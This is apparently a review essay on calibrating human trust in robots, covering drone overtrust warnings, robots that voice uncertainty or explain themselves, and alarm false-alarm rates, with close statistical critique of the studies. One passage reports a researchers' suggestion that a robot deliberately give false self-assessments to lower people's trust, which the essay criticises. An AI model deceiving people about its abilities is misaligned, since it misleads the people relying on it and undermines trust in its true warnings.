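The researchers wanted to warn only people who were trusting the drone too much, so the system had to identify them from their choices. In the rule for the visitor at the junction, *r* was the person's estimate of the chance that the robot is right, and *s* the estimate of their own chance. Let *R* and *S* be the true chances. Okamura and Yamada count a person as overtrusting when

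*r* > *s* and *R* < *S*

Overtrust here means that a person thinks the drone is better at the job than they are, when it isn't. This is narrower than the usual meaning. Someone who thinks the drone is right 80% of the time, when the real figure is 50%, doesn't count if they trust themselves even more.

The system can't observe *r* or *s* directly, so it infers that *r* is larger whenever someone clicks Auto. It uses the weather for the other half of the rule. The researchers controlled the drone's accuracy and correctly assumed that people would do better than the drone in the storm.

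The system warned people who chose Auto in the storm only if they had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. According to the paper, no warnings appeared before the tenth checkpoint, although its table of warning rates starts at the ninth. Each warning came just after the click, and the paper doesn't mention a way to undo it. The warning could change what people did at the next checkpoint, but it probably came too late for the current one.

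Participants may also have clicked Auto for reasons other than too much faith in the drone. Some may have underrated their own eyesight, and others may have worried about running out of time. The researchers expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. Someone who chose Auto at the six fair-weather checkpoints and inspected the other 16 manually would therefore need 520 seconds, but the limit was 510. So a participant who wanted to finish had some reason to choose Auto even while doubting the drone. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may value speed or a lighter workload, and they suggest adjusting *S* for how much a person wants to do the task manually.

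### The five groups

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five groups. One group got no warning. Another saw a red warning sign shaped like an upside-down triangle, and a third saw an animated drone with cartoon eyes and an unhappy face. A fourth heard a tone that fell from 400 to 250 Hz. The fifth read the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

This message, which the paper calls the "verbal" cue, was written in a balloon near the Auto button. Like the sign and the face, it stayed on the screen for two seconds. The tone, which played once, was the only audible warning in the experiment.

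| Warning | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | Sensitivity (d′), storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Red sign | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Text | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Animated face | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The storm figures cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints. People who got the text inspected 63% of these by hand, significantly more than the 22% inspected by people who got no warning (p < 0.01). No other warning had a significant effect compared with no warning. The text also did significantly better than the face (p = 0.04), but not significantly better than the tone or the sign. The experiment gives good evidence that the text worked, but much weaker evidence that it worked better than the tone.

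The results don't show whether the tone made more people switch to manual inspection. People in the tone group inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than before it (p = 0.03), while the change in the group without a warning wasn't significant. Okamura and Yamada count this in favour of their hypothesis that warnings change people's choices, but some people will switch to manual in a storm even without a warning. The rate rose by 22 percentage points with the tone and by 7 without a warning, and a direct comparison of the two groups in the storm found no significant difference. The tone group had only 22 people, so these results are consistent with either a useful effect or none.

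The warnings also affected how well people and the drone together told potholes from clean road. Sensitivity, or d′, measures this and accounts for both missed potholes and false alarms. A score of zero is no better than guessing. All the groups scored between 1.35 and 1.62 in good weather and much lower in the storm. In the storm, only the text group did significantly better than the group without a warning (p = 0.04). Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, didn't differ significantly among the five groups.

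Each group's accuracy is still close to what one would expect from how often it inspected checkpoints by hand. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, the text group, which inspected 63% of checkpoints by hand, should have been right about 73% of the time, and the tone group, which inspected 42%, about 65%. They scored 72% and 65%. Even the text group could have gained another 14 points by always ignoring the drone.

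The difference between the text and tone groups grew as the storm went on. At the tenth checkpoint, 45% of the text group and 64% of the tone group made a choice that triggered a warning. By the fifteenth, the text group was down to 7%, but half the tone group triggered a warning at every checkpoint from the twelfth to the fifteenth. Repeating the tone doesn't seem to have persuaded the people who ignored it at first.

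### Who was left to count

These results come from 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 flew the drone away from the checkpoints by mistake and didn't inspect enough of them in time. Losing 40% of the participants matters most if the warnings affected who was lost. The paper doesn't report how many people started in each group, but if the groups were equal, each had about 39. The text group and the group without a warning would then have lost about a quarter of their members, and the sign and face groups about half. The groups could have been uneven from the start by chance. But if the flashing sign or the gloomy cartoon face made some people lose control of the drone, those who remained were no longer a random sample.

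The groups may also have been poorly matched. According to the paper, nobody had yet received a warning at the ninth checkpoint, but 78% of the red-sign group already met the conditions for one, compared with 48% of the text group and 55% of the tone group. Some of the text's apparent advantage over the sign may therefore reflect a difference between the groups that existed before either warning appeared.

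### Why the tone might have done less

Okamura and Yamada suggest that participants may have missed the tone because of the thunder and the drone's noise. They also point out that only the text mentioned a choice, which may have helped people work out what to do next. They considered the sign and the face easy to see, but being noticeable wasn't enough.

The experiment can't properly test either explanation. Testing whether noise hid the tone would have required a group that heard it in a silent storm, or at least a question about whether participants had noticed and understood it. Participants adjusted their volume to a 400 Hz beep beforehand, but that doesn't show what they heard over the thunder. To test the wording, the researchers could have shown another group a balloon that said only "Caution". A spoken recording of the original written message would have separated the effect of its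 wording from the effect of reading it rather than hearing it.

Noise alone is a poor explanation for the results. The red triangle was visual, so thunder couldn't mask it, yet people who saw it chose the manual option no more often than those who heard the tone. It seems more likely that all three wordless warnings shared a problem, perhaps that people had to guess what they meant.

An earlier experiment shows that the same tone can change people's choices. In *Proposing Artificial Subtle Expressions as an Intuitive Notification Methodology* (Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues, 2010), 19 students played a treasure-hunting game beside a small LEGO robot. The robot suggested which of three hills hid a coin, and a fraction of a second later it played either a flat tone or one that fell from 400 to 250 Hz. Nobody explained the tones. The students rejected an average of 4.6 out of 10 suggestions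 that ended in the falling tone, but only 1.7 out of 10 that ended in the flat one.

Most of that difference came from a few people. Fourteen students said they hadn't noticed the tones, and they rejected an average of 3.4 suggestions after the falling tone and 2.3 after the flat one, a small but significant difference. The averages imply that the other five, who said they had understood the tones at once, rejected about 8 out of 10 after the falling tone and almost none after the flat one. The falling tone was a powerful warning for those who understood it, but only about a quarter of the students did. It also misled them, because the robot was always right and anyone who heeded the tone lost coins.

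The students had two advantages over the people flying the drone. They also heard a flat tone, so they could notice the contrast, and the tone came right after a spoken suggestion. Komatsu and colleagues intend such sounds to qualify a message and say the sounds have no meaning outside a conversation. In the drone experiment, the tone followed the participant's own click, so participants could easily have mistaken the falling beep for the sound of the button.

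Spoken doubt might be easier to interpret than a tone. *How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?* (Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2012) compared the tones with speech in a similar game, in which a car navigation system gave the advice. To express doubt, the system played the falling tone, spoke slowly with a questioning intonation, or added the Japanese for "I guess so". The 20 students accepted about as much advice with each kind of signal. But this comparison combines confident and doubtful advice. If spoken doubt led students to reject more of the doubtful advice and spoken confidence led them to accept more of the confident advice, the two effects could cancel out. The students also found out after each choice whether the advice had been right, so they could have learned what any of the signals meant.

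The kind of signal did affect how much the students liked the system. They preferred both kinds of speech to the tone when the system's doubts were accurate, but preferred the tone when its expressed confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

### Obeying the message or doubting the drone

The written message may have worked for reasons that had little to do with trust. Participants had only two buttons, so telling them that their choice might not be a good idea amounted to telling them to press the other one. A warning like "I may be mistaken" doesn't tell people what to do. Following the written message took one click and about five extra seconds, and participants could have followed it without trusting the drone any less.

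Okamura and Yamada measured participants' choices but didn't ask how much they trusted the drone. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* says their approach "improved trust and team performance", which is more than these measurements can show. One way to test whether the message affected trust would be to show it when the drone was accurate. People who were thinking about the drone's reliability would look at the weather and the gauge and carry on, while people who were simply obeying the message would switch to manual and do worse.

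People without a warning could see the gauge drop and could see and hear the storm, yet they still left 78% of the storm inspections to the drone. Okamura and Yamada suggest that they noticed the change but didn't work out what it meant for their choices, and might have done so with more time. They conclude that continuous information isn't always enough to correct overtrust, and that a warning at the right moment can be. But every group had the gauge, so the experiment doesn't show what it contributed. It also doesn't show that the text worked because of its timing, since the text differed from the gauge in its wording and its place on the screen too. Displaying the same sentence throughout the storm would have been a fairer comparison.

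*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. People decided whether to do a task themselves or leave it to an AI, and the cue was the AI's confidence in its answer. The system decided when to show the cue by predicting what each person would do with and without it. In a comparison condition, it chose at random. As the system showed fewer cues, people's decisions got worse, but less so when it used the predictions than when it chose at random (p = 0.007 for the difference). So choosing when to show a cue can help even when its content stays the same.

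### Later warnings that respond to choices

Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), reports two further drone experiments. Both used text warnings because text had done best earlier. In the pothole task, 70 people inspected eight checkpoints in each of three spells of weather. The message now also appeared when people relied on the drone too little by repeatedly choosing Manual in good weather.

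| Order of weather | Warning | Manual choices, first spell | Second spell | Third spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | None | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Good, storm, good | Text | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Storm, good, storm | None | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Storm, good, storm | Text | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Among people who started in good weather, those who got the text used the drone less during the storm and went back to it afterwards, when it was working again. This seems to be what a designer would want. The message may have encouraged them to return, since it also appeared when they avoided the drone in good weather.

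For people who started in a storm, the text made no visible difference at first, with manual rates of 45% and 46%. By the second storm, people without warnings chose manual 63% of the time, apparently because they had learned to. The text may be most useful for breaking a habit people form while the drone works well. Okamura tested for changes within each group but not for differences in choices between the warned and unwarned groups. In the storm that followed good weather, sensitivity was also similar with and without the text, at 1.25 and 1.12.

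Researchers have since tried other triggers. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2020) designed a self-driving car that changes its communication style to encourage drivers who trust it too little and warn those who trust it too much. This cut by about 40% the average time drivers spent trusting the car too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a low trust rating from the user triggers an explanation supporting the AI's answer. This addresses only too little trust, but the design includes a group that always sees the explanation, the kind of comparison the pothole experiment lacked.

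Sound might help more when people's eyes are busy. In the dissertation's last experiment, 32 people flew a drone along a narrow 10-kilometre course and could take over from its autopilot at any time. A storm made the autopilot less accurate, and one group saw a text warning in front of the drone when they seemed to be relying on the autopilot too much or too little. During the storm, this group steered by hand 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the group without warnings. They strayed from the centre of the course by an average of 2.4 metres, compared with 3.5 metres for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

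Okamura thinks the text had a milder effect here because reading while steering takes effort, and suggests that a sign or a sound might work better. Researchers don't seem to have tested this suggestion with the falling tone. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for this kind of warning, continually subtracts its estimate of a machine's trustworthiness from its estimate of the user's trust. When the gap passes a set threshold, it displays a warning on the screen and sends a prompt to the language model the user is using.

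## Robots that say how sure they are

Okamura and Yamada recorded what people did after a warning but didn't ask how much they trusted the drone. Most researchers who have studied robots that talk about their own doubts have asked participants to rate the robot, sometimes repeatedly, but have given them little or no chance to ignore it.

This makes the results hard to apply to the visitor at the junction. To heed a spoken warning, the visitor has to trust what the robot says about itself while doubting its directions, and a question like "How much do you trust the robot?" measures both kinds of trust at once. If a robot's score goes up after it admits that it may be wrong, people may be giving it credit for candour, and they could be either more or less willing to follow it than before.

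### A scouting drone that gives percentages

In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed people videos of a search through two abandoned houses, filmed in virtual reality from the searcher's point of view. A small drone that looked like a big insect flew ahead. At the start of each of the three floors, a computerised voice reported whether the drone had detected danger and advised the searcher to go carefully or move forward.

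Everyone watched both houses, with a different drone in each. One drone gave plain advice, and the other added a figure, as in "danger detected in this environment with 80% certainty". On the first floor, both drones were right. On the second, both wrongly reported that the way was clear, one of them with 70% certainty, and the searcher walked into a thief, who ran off, or a smoking bomb, which was a dud. On the third, both drones again reported that the way was clear, and the one that gave figures was 75% certain.

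Kox and colleagues ran the study with 64 civilians aged 18 to 30 and then with 65 military personnel, all men. Participants rated the drone on eight statements, using a six-point scale, after the first floor, right after the error, and after the third piece of advice.

| Average trust (1–6) | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|
| After correct advice | 4.45 | 4.19 |
| After the error | 2.73 | 2.71 |
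| After the third piece of advice | 3.29 | 3.43 |
| Drone with percentages, all three ratings | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Drone without percentages, all three ratings | 3.36 | 3.35 |

Both groups trusted the drone that gave percentages slightly more (p = 0.007 for civilians and 0.021 for the military). Among civilians, the extra trust appeared only after the error. The two drones scored almost the same after the first floor, but the one that gave percentages was 0.43 points ahead once both had been wrong. Someone who hears "70%" has been told to expect three mistakes in ten, so one mistake is less surprising. Kox and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which people judged a robot less harshly when something went wrong if they had heard beforehand that the task was hard for it.

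In the military group, trust didn't fall significantly less when the robot gave percentages (p = 0.092). This is weak evidence that soldiers and civilians respond differently, because the civilian result was fairly close to the significance threshold (p = 0.040) and the researchers analysed the two groups separately instead of testing the difference between them. The groups also differed in age and sex.

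Half the participants also heard the drone apologise after its error and blame a faulty camera. The apology helped restore civilians' trust but had no significant effect on the military group. Some soldiers explained afterwards that admitting "I was wrong" is normal in their work but saying sorry is not. The way a robot admits an error may therefore have to suit the people who hear it.

For an error warning, trust matters most after the drone has said "70%" and before the thief appears, but nobody rated their trust then. The closest measurement is the third rating, which participants gave just after hearing "75% certainty" and before finding out whether the advice was right. Civilians still trusted that drone 0.35 points more than the one that expressed no doubt. So, at least after an error, hearing about a one-in-four chance of another mistake didn't make them warier of the drone than hearing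 nothing about it.

We can't tell what participants would have done themselves. The researchers had planned to let people walk through the houses, but the pandemic forced them to use videos, in which the searcher always carried on. If a floor is clear with 70% certainty, there is a 30% chance that it isn't, and plenty of people would creep along the wall at those odds. A searcher can think the drone is probably right and still slow down, since a bomb could kill them and being careful takes only a minute. The drone, however, followed its figure with advice to move forward that took no account of its uncertainty.

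A later study with one of the same authors found no benefit from stating reliability. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt had 606 people watch a first responder question a text chatbot about a building on fire. Some participants read beforehand that the chatbot was right about 75% of the time. Others read this and also saw its answers coloured dark blue where it was fairly certain and light blue where it wasn't. Those told nothing about its reliability trusted it most, at about 4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.72 and 4.79 for the other two groups. The paper reports a p-value of 0.072 for this difference, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.04, so it is unclear whether the difference was significant. All three groups were about equally inclined to send a team into the building.

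However, only 51% of those who got the general figure, and 62% of those who also saw the colours, said afterwards that they had received any information about reliability. The video also didn't reveal any mistakes by the chatbot. The drone's percentages helped its reputation among civilians only after an error, so the two results may not conflict, and admitting fallibility may do little for a machine's reputation until it makes a mistake.

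### "I can" and "I cannot"

In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), the robot described its limits much more bluntly. The 32 participants wore headsets that showed a virtual robot arm in the real room. They placed electric car batteries in front of the arm and told it which screws to loosen. The first of the five batteries had no rusty screws, and the last had only rusty ones. The researchers told participants that the arm could certainly handle normal screws but might not manage rusty ones, and that the battery could explode if the arm hit it by mistake.

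Every participant first did one run with an arm that loosened every screw and another with an arm that failed on the rusty ones. The failing arm got stuck, didn't deliver screws to the bin, and finally hit a battery, which exploded. Neither arm predicted how it would do. Half the participants then did two more runs with the working arm, and the other half did two more with the failing one. In these runs, the arm said "I can" or "I cannot" whenever someone chose a rusty screw. What it said was always true in one run and always false in the other. After each run, participants rated their overall trust in the robot on a single scale from 1 to 7.

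| | No forecast | True forecast | False forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that works | 5.81 | 5.62 ("I can") | 4.50 ("I cannot") |
| Arm that fails | 3.25 | 4.88 ("I cannot") | 4.19 ("I can") |

Participants rated the failing arm 1.6 points higher when it announced its failures in advance (p = 0.015). Its average rating was also slightly higher than that of the arm that said it couldn't do the jobs and then did them all perfectly, although different people rated the two. Most participants said afterwards that they had taken "I cannot" as a warning, and they thought well of the robot for giving it. Truthfully saying "I can" did not improve the ratings of an arm that was already working.

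Some of that gain may not be due to honesty. The runs without forecasts always came first, so by the time the failing arm spoke, its users had already experienced one explosion and knew what to expect. Their trust was also almost a point higher after false assurances than after no forecast, though this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.074). False assurances probably don't raise trust by themselves, so familiarity, or simply hearing the robot speak, may have raised trust after both kinds of forecast. The fairest comparison is between the two runs with forecasts, because the same 16 people did both and the researchers balanced the order. Trust was 0.69 points higher after true warnings than after false assurances, but the paper reports no test of that difference.

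The experiment could have measured reliance if participants had been able to refuse the arm's help. After saying "I cannot", the arm waited for the participant to say "Go". Some people hesitated, but the researchers gave them no way to refuse because they wanted them to see what happened next. We therefore don't know how many would have left the rusty screw alone, which was the sensible thing to do. The arm could not loosen rusty screws but reliably predicted that it would fail, so someone could rate it highly and still never use it on one again. The average rating of 4.88 could reflect high trust in the arm's predictions despite very little trust in its ability to do the task.

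Alhaji and colleagues mention an experiment with a remotely operated robot that indicated how confident it was in its sensor data. Its operators got better at dividing control between themselves and the robot, but their trust stayed the same. Kox and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which people who could see how uncertain an automated car was spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when they had to. This is close to the effect one would want from an error warning, and it could easily have gone undetected in a trust questionnaire.

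Alhaji and colleagues also suggest that a robot could deliberately give incorrect feedback to lower people's trust when it is too high. This might well work, since a false "I cannot" cut trust in the working arm from 5.81 to 4.50. But people would also learn not to believe what the robot says about itself, so they would have no reason to heed a true warning.

### A tutor that hesitates

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) measured people's behaviour. Forty Swedish high-school students each worked with a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, to decide whether eight statements about electric circuits were true or false. They had covered the theory in class. For each statement, the student chose an answer, the robot gave its own answer and four arguments for it, and the student then gave a final answer. The students did not find out during the task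 whether they or the robot had been right.

The robot was right on four of the questions, and for these the researchers made it seem certain, neutral or uncertain. The certain robot said things like "I'm convinced that it's true", spoke 10% faster than normal, looked straight at the student and nodded. The uncertain one said "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true", spoke 10% slower, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. Its doubt was noticeable but fairly mild. A separate group of 59 people rated clips on a scale from 1 (highly uncertain) to 7 (highly certain), and gave the uncertain robot 2.86, the neutral one 4.45 and the certain one 5.50.

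When students disagreed with the robot at first, they switched to its answer 94.4% of the time if it seemed certain, 82.6% if it was neutral and 71.4% if it seemed uncertain. Given the other totals in the paper, these percentages must be 17 of 18 disagreements, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14. The difference between the certain and uncertain robots was significant in a statistical model that allowed for the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions (p = 0.001). With so few cases, that result depends heavily on the model. A simple comparison of 17 out of 18 with 10 out of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.14. The uncertain robot didn't differ significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.083), the comparison that most resembles adding a warning to ordinary guidance.

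All these students were moving from a wrong answer to a right one. If the effect is real, expressing doubt therefore makes people less likely to accept guidance that would have helped them. González-Oliveras and colleagues didn't measure whether it also stops people following wrong guidance, because the robot always spoke in the neutral manner on the two other questions, where it was wrong.

Those two questions were the easiest of the eight, and 45 of the students' 80 first answers to them were right. After listening to the robot, students changed 34 of those 45 answers to wrong ones. The other 35 answers were wrong from the start and stayed wrong, although the robot's flawed arguments might have revealed the mistake, so 69 of the 80 final answers were wrong. If an uncertain manner had reduced switching here by the same proportion as on the other questions, compared with the neutral manner,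 students would still have changed about 29 right answers to wrong ones, instead of 34. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that a hesitant voice and a tilted head offer little protection when a robot gives four arguments for a wrong answer.

How sure the robot sounded on earlier questions may have affected whether students followed its wrong answers. Each wrong answer came after two questions on which the robot had been certain, neutral or uncertain. The share of right answers then fell by 58 percentage points among students with the certain robot, 40 points with the neutral one and 29 points with the uncertain one. The researchers found no significant effect of the earlier questions, and the groups may have started with different shares of right answers. It would still be worth testing whether a robot that admits doubt on one question makes people more careful on the next. Students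 who used language models more than average were significantly more likely to go along with the robot when it was wrong.

The hesitant robot may have kept most of its influence because it gave the same four arguments whatever its manner. A student who followed the steps from Ohm's law to a dimmer bulb had good reason to accept the conclusion, however nervously the robot presented it. A robot pointing down a corridor usually gives no reasons, so visitors have to rely mostly on how confident it seems, and hesitation might reduce its influence more.

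### Explaining instead of doubting

Designers who worry about overtrust often propose that a robot should explain itself. *Who Should I Believe?* tested this idea with a health-care robot that never expressed any doubt. In an online study, 176 people each watched one of four videos, which varied in how transparent and how sociable the robot was. In each video, the robot tells a user that it is 4 p.m. and time for some medication. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m. and questions the robot. The low-transparency robot just states its information, while the high-transparency robot gives details from its records, including that the schedule had been changed on an iPad through the family's shared account.

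Participants then said what they would do in the user's place. Of those who chose one of the two times, 61 out of 83 (73%) chose the robot's time when it gave no explanation and 52 out of 83 (63%) when it did. The difference wasn't significant, and with groups of this size the true effect could range from a drop of about 25 percentage points to a slight rise. Trust scores also hardly differed between the videos.

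The explanation clearly changed whom people blamed. Without it, half of them thought the user had made a mistake, and about 5% thought somebody else had altered the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought somebody else had altered the information. People in the latter group took the medication at the robot's time in only 34% of cases, far less often than those who blamed the user. People formed these beliefs themselves, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest a simple reason why the overall effect was small. Most people who accepted the robot's specific reason to doubt its information didn't follow the robot, but only a minority accepted it.

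Overall, 68% of participants followed the robot, which the researchers describe as overtrust. That description is debatable because the video doesn't settle which time was right. If a partner had moved the dose to 4 p.m. on a doctor's advice, the people who followed the robot were right. The memory also belonged to a character in a video, and people may defend their own memories more stubbornly.

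### When doubt makes advice more persuasive

All the studies so far either found that expressed doubt lowered people's acceptance of what a robot told them or did not show what people would have done. Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues found in *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility* that expressed doubt can also make people more likely to agree.

In one study, 38 undergraduates read short puzzles to a humanoid robot called Lucas over what looked like a video link. One puzzle was roughly this: if James does regular aerobic exercise, he strengthens his heart, but James didn't strengthen his heart, so what follows? Lucas replied with an explanation, such as that James had a congenital heart defect, and the student said whether they agreed. For half the students, Lucas was always confident, with wide eyes and openings like "That's easy." For the other half, he narrowed his eyes,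 furrowed his brow and began with phrases like "Hmm, that's a tough one." Nearly half the students guessed correctly that the replies were recordings.

Students agreed with 75% of the uncertain robot's explanations and 63% of the confident robot's. The evidence for a difference is modest. The researchers got a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test, which counts a difference in only one direction, although they had described reasons to expect either result. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between students and between puzzles, also gave 0.04.

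In a second experiment, with 45 students, Lucas gave explanations for half the puzzles and logical deductions for the rest. A deduction here would be that James didn't exercise regularly. Students again accepted more explanations from the uncertain robot, but his manner didn't affect how many deductions they accepted. Khemlani and colleagues propose that a furrowed brow and a "hmm" suggest careful thought. That would help persuade people of an explanation, because the speaker has to choose among several possibilities, but this kind of deduction has only one answer. Their account is plausible, but students accepted 87% of the deductions overall, so there was little room for his manner to raise that figure.

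The difference between the two robots may also have arisen only because the confident one put students off. The study had no neutral version to compare them with, and a robot that says "That's easy" about every puzzle may be irritating. The students who agreed with the robot also weren't making a mistake, because the explanations were all reasonable and none was the official right answer.

Two differences may explain why doubt helped Lucas and hurt the tutor. First, Lucas's "That's a tough one" describes the puzzle, and a person who finds a puzzle tough and then answers it sounds like someone who has worked on it. The tutor's "I'm a little unsure but I think it is true" describes the answer. The contrast isn't perfect, because Lucas also sometimes said he didn't know for sure. Second, the students with the tutor had already committed to an answer, so they had something to fall back on when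 the robot disagreed and sounded unsure, while Lucas's listeners hadn't had to come up with their own answer.

A visitor at the junction could be in either position. Someone who has already spotted the exit sign is like the student with an answer, and "I may be mistaken" might be enough to send them the other way. Someone who has no idea where the exit is could take the same words as a sign that the robot has chosen its route carefully. If so, the warning would do least for the people who depend most on the robot, and might even make them more likely to follow it. Nobody has tested this in a building, but it would be a mistake to assume that a spoken warning can't do harm.

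Whether people hear doubt as honesty seems to be a separate matter, and it depends more on what happens next. The failing robot arm said "I cannot" and then visibly failed, so its users could see that it had told the truth. Civilians gave the drone extra credit for its percentages only after it had been wrong. In an evacuation, a visitor probably won't find out whether the warning was true until after choosing a corridor, which is too late for the robot to have earned credit for honesty.

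A robot that shows doubt can also seem incompetent. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* reports an experiment in which people lost confidence in a robot's competence, and relied on it less, when its final decisions leaned heavily on their estimates. Deferring to someone is modest, but it also suggests that the robot has little to contribute. An error warning with the same effect would help when the robot was wrong, but it would also make people less likely to follow correct guidance.

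Much of the research on robots that explain themselves has aimed to prevent this loss of confidence. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, note that hand-written explanations can help to maintain trust in a system that isn't fully reliable. This helps when people would otherwise abandon a robot after one mistake, but the visitor who is about to walk into a storeroom needs to trust the robot less.

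Stated doubt can lead people to reject mainly the bad advice when it comes with something they can check. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged moves from a puzzle game in which an AI partner places pieces that the person describes. Participants couldn't see the board. When they read only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the message also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt if the move was wrong, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. The messages were written, participants only said how they would respond, and the 36% reflects the description and the doubt together. The description probably matters a great deal, because someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads about a blue one can tell what has gone wrong. A guide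 robot could similarly say, "I am taking you to the door beside the kitchen, but I may be mistaken." However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and added the doubt only to those, whereas a robot wouldn't know which of its directions were wrong.

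## Whether the warning actually predicts errors

A real robot would sometimes warn people about correct directions and fail to warn them about wrong ones. How much weight a visitor should give its warnings depends on how often it makes each mistake, and a first-time visitor doesn't know that.

People can learn from experience whether a warning predicts errors. *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with a robot that scratched its head before some of its mistakes. The gesture was silent, so the experiments don't test audible warnings, but they are relevant because the gesture predicted mistakes for some participants and not for others. It was equally visible to both groups, so a difference between them should reflect what they had learned about its meaning.

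### How far a gesture should move an estimate

The first study had 49 trials, and the analysis covered 58 people. A mistake followed six of the robot's seven gestures for one group, but only one of the seven for another.

Suppose the robot made seven mistakes in the 49 trials. Before any gesture, the odds of a mistake are then 7 to 42, or 1 to 6. Bayes' rule gives the odds once the robot has scratched its head:

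odds after = odds before × P(gesture | mistake) / P(gesture | no mistake)

The predictive gesture comes before six of the seven mistakes and only one of the 42 successes, which makes it 36 times as likely before a mistake as before a success. When the robot makes this gesture, the odds of a mistake rise from 1:6 to 6:1, which takes the chance from 14% to 86%. The unpredictive gesture comes before one of the seven mistakes and six of the 42 successes. It is equally likely before a mistake and before a success, so the chance of a mistake stays at 14% when this second robot scratches its head.

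At the junction, the predictive gesture would cut *r*, the visitor's estimate of the chance that the robot is right, from 86% to 14%. A visitor with a 50% chance of finding the exit alone should then stop following the robot. The robot is wrong in only one of the 42 trials without the gesture, so *r* should rise to about 98% when the gesture is absent. A warning that predicts errors well therefore also gives people a better reason to follow the robot when it gives no warning.

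Participants rated the robot whose gestures predicted errors as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable than the one whose gestures did not. In the second study, which used a real robot, participants who had learned what the gesture meant stepped in right after it to prevent the mistake. So people can think better of a robot because of its warnings and also be readier to overrule it.

In principle, this kind of learning can be quick. A mistake is six times as likely right after the predictive kind of gesture as after the other kind. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely should be 86% sure that a gesture is predictive after seeing one mistake follow it, and 97% sure after two. But people also have to notice the signal and connect it with the mistakes, which most of Komatsu and colleagues' students failed to do with the falling tone. They also have to find out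 when the robot was wrong. A visitor led through a building may never discover that there was a shorter way, and so may never learn which warnings were true.

### When most warnings are false

Researchers who study alarms in factories, aircraft and cars distinguish two kinds of failure, false alarms and misses. For a guide robot, a false alarm is a warning about a correct direction, and a miss is a wrong direction given without a warning.

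When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber true warnings. Suppose the robot that is right at nine junctions out of ten warns before 80% of its wrong directions and 40% of its right ones. Over 100 junctions, it gives 8 true warnings and 36 false ones. Its direction is therefore right 82% of the time even after a warning, and a stranger with an even chance of finding the way alone would do better to keep following. For at least half of its warnings to be true, the robot could warn before no more than about 9% of its right directions, if it still warned before 80% of its wrong ones.

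Designers have a reason to accept false alarms, because a lower threshold for warning produces more of them but fewer misses (Ugarov et al., 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*). According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, safety-related workplaces usually set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and people respond to them more slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

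The 80% and 40% in the example come from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked containers that might be faulty. The researchers varied how many containers were really faulty, so that the alarm was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer that sounded when they decided wrongly, and then saw the alarm's actual record, so they knew exactly how reliable it was.

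In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, those whose alarm was right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of its warnings, while those whose alarm was right at least 70% of the time acted on nearly all of them. Correct and incorrect decisions carried equal stakes, so the best policy was to obey every alarm if most were true and to ignore every alarm if most were false. Of the 35 people whose alarm was right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. The cry-wolf effect was therefore a rational response for many of these people.

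In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their responses to those rates, answering about three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. Matching lowers accuracy in that case. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and obeys 75% of them will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who obeys them all. Visitors who treated a robot's warnings this way would sometimes ignore a warning that was probably true.

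### Somewhere to look

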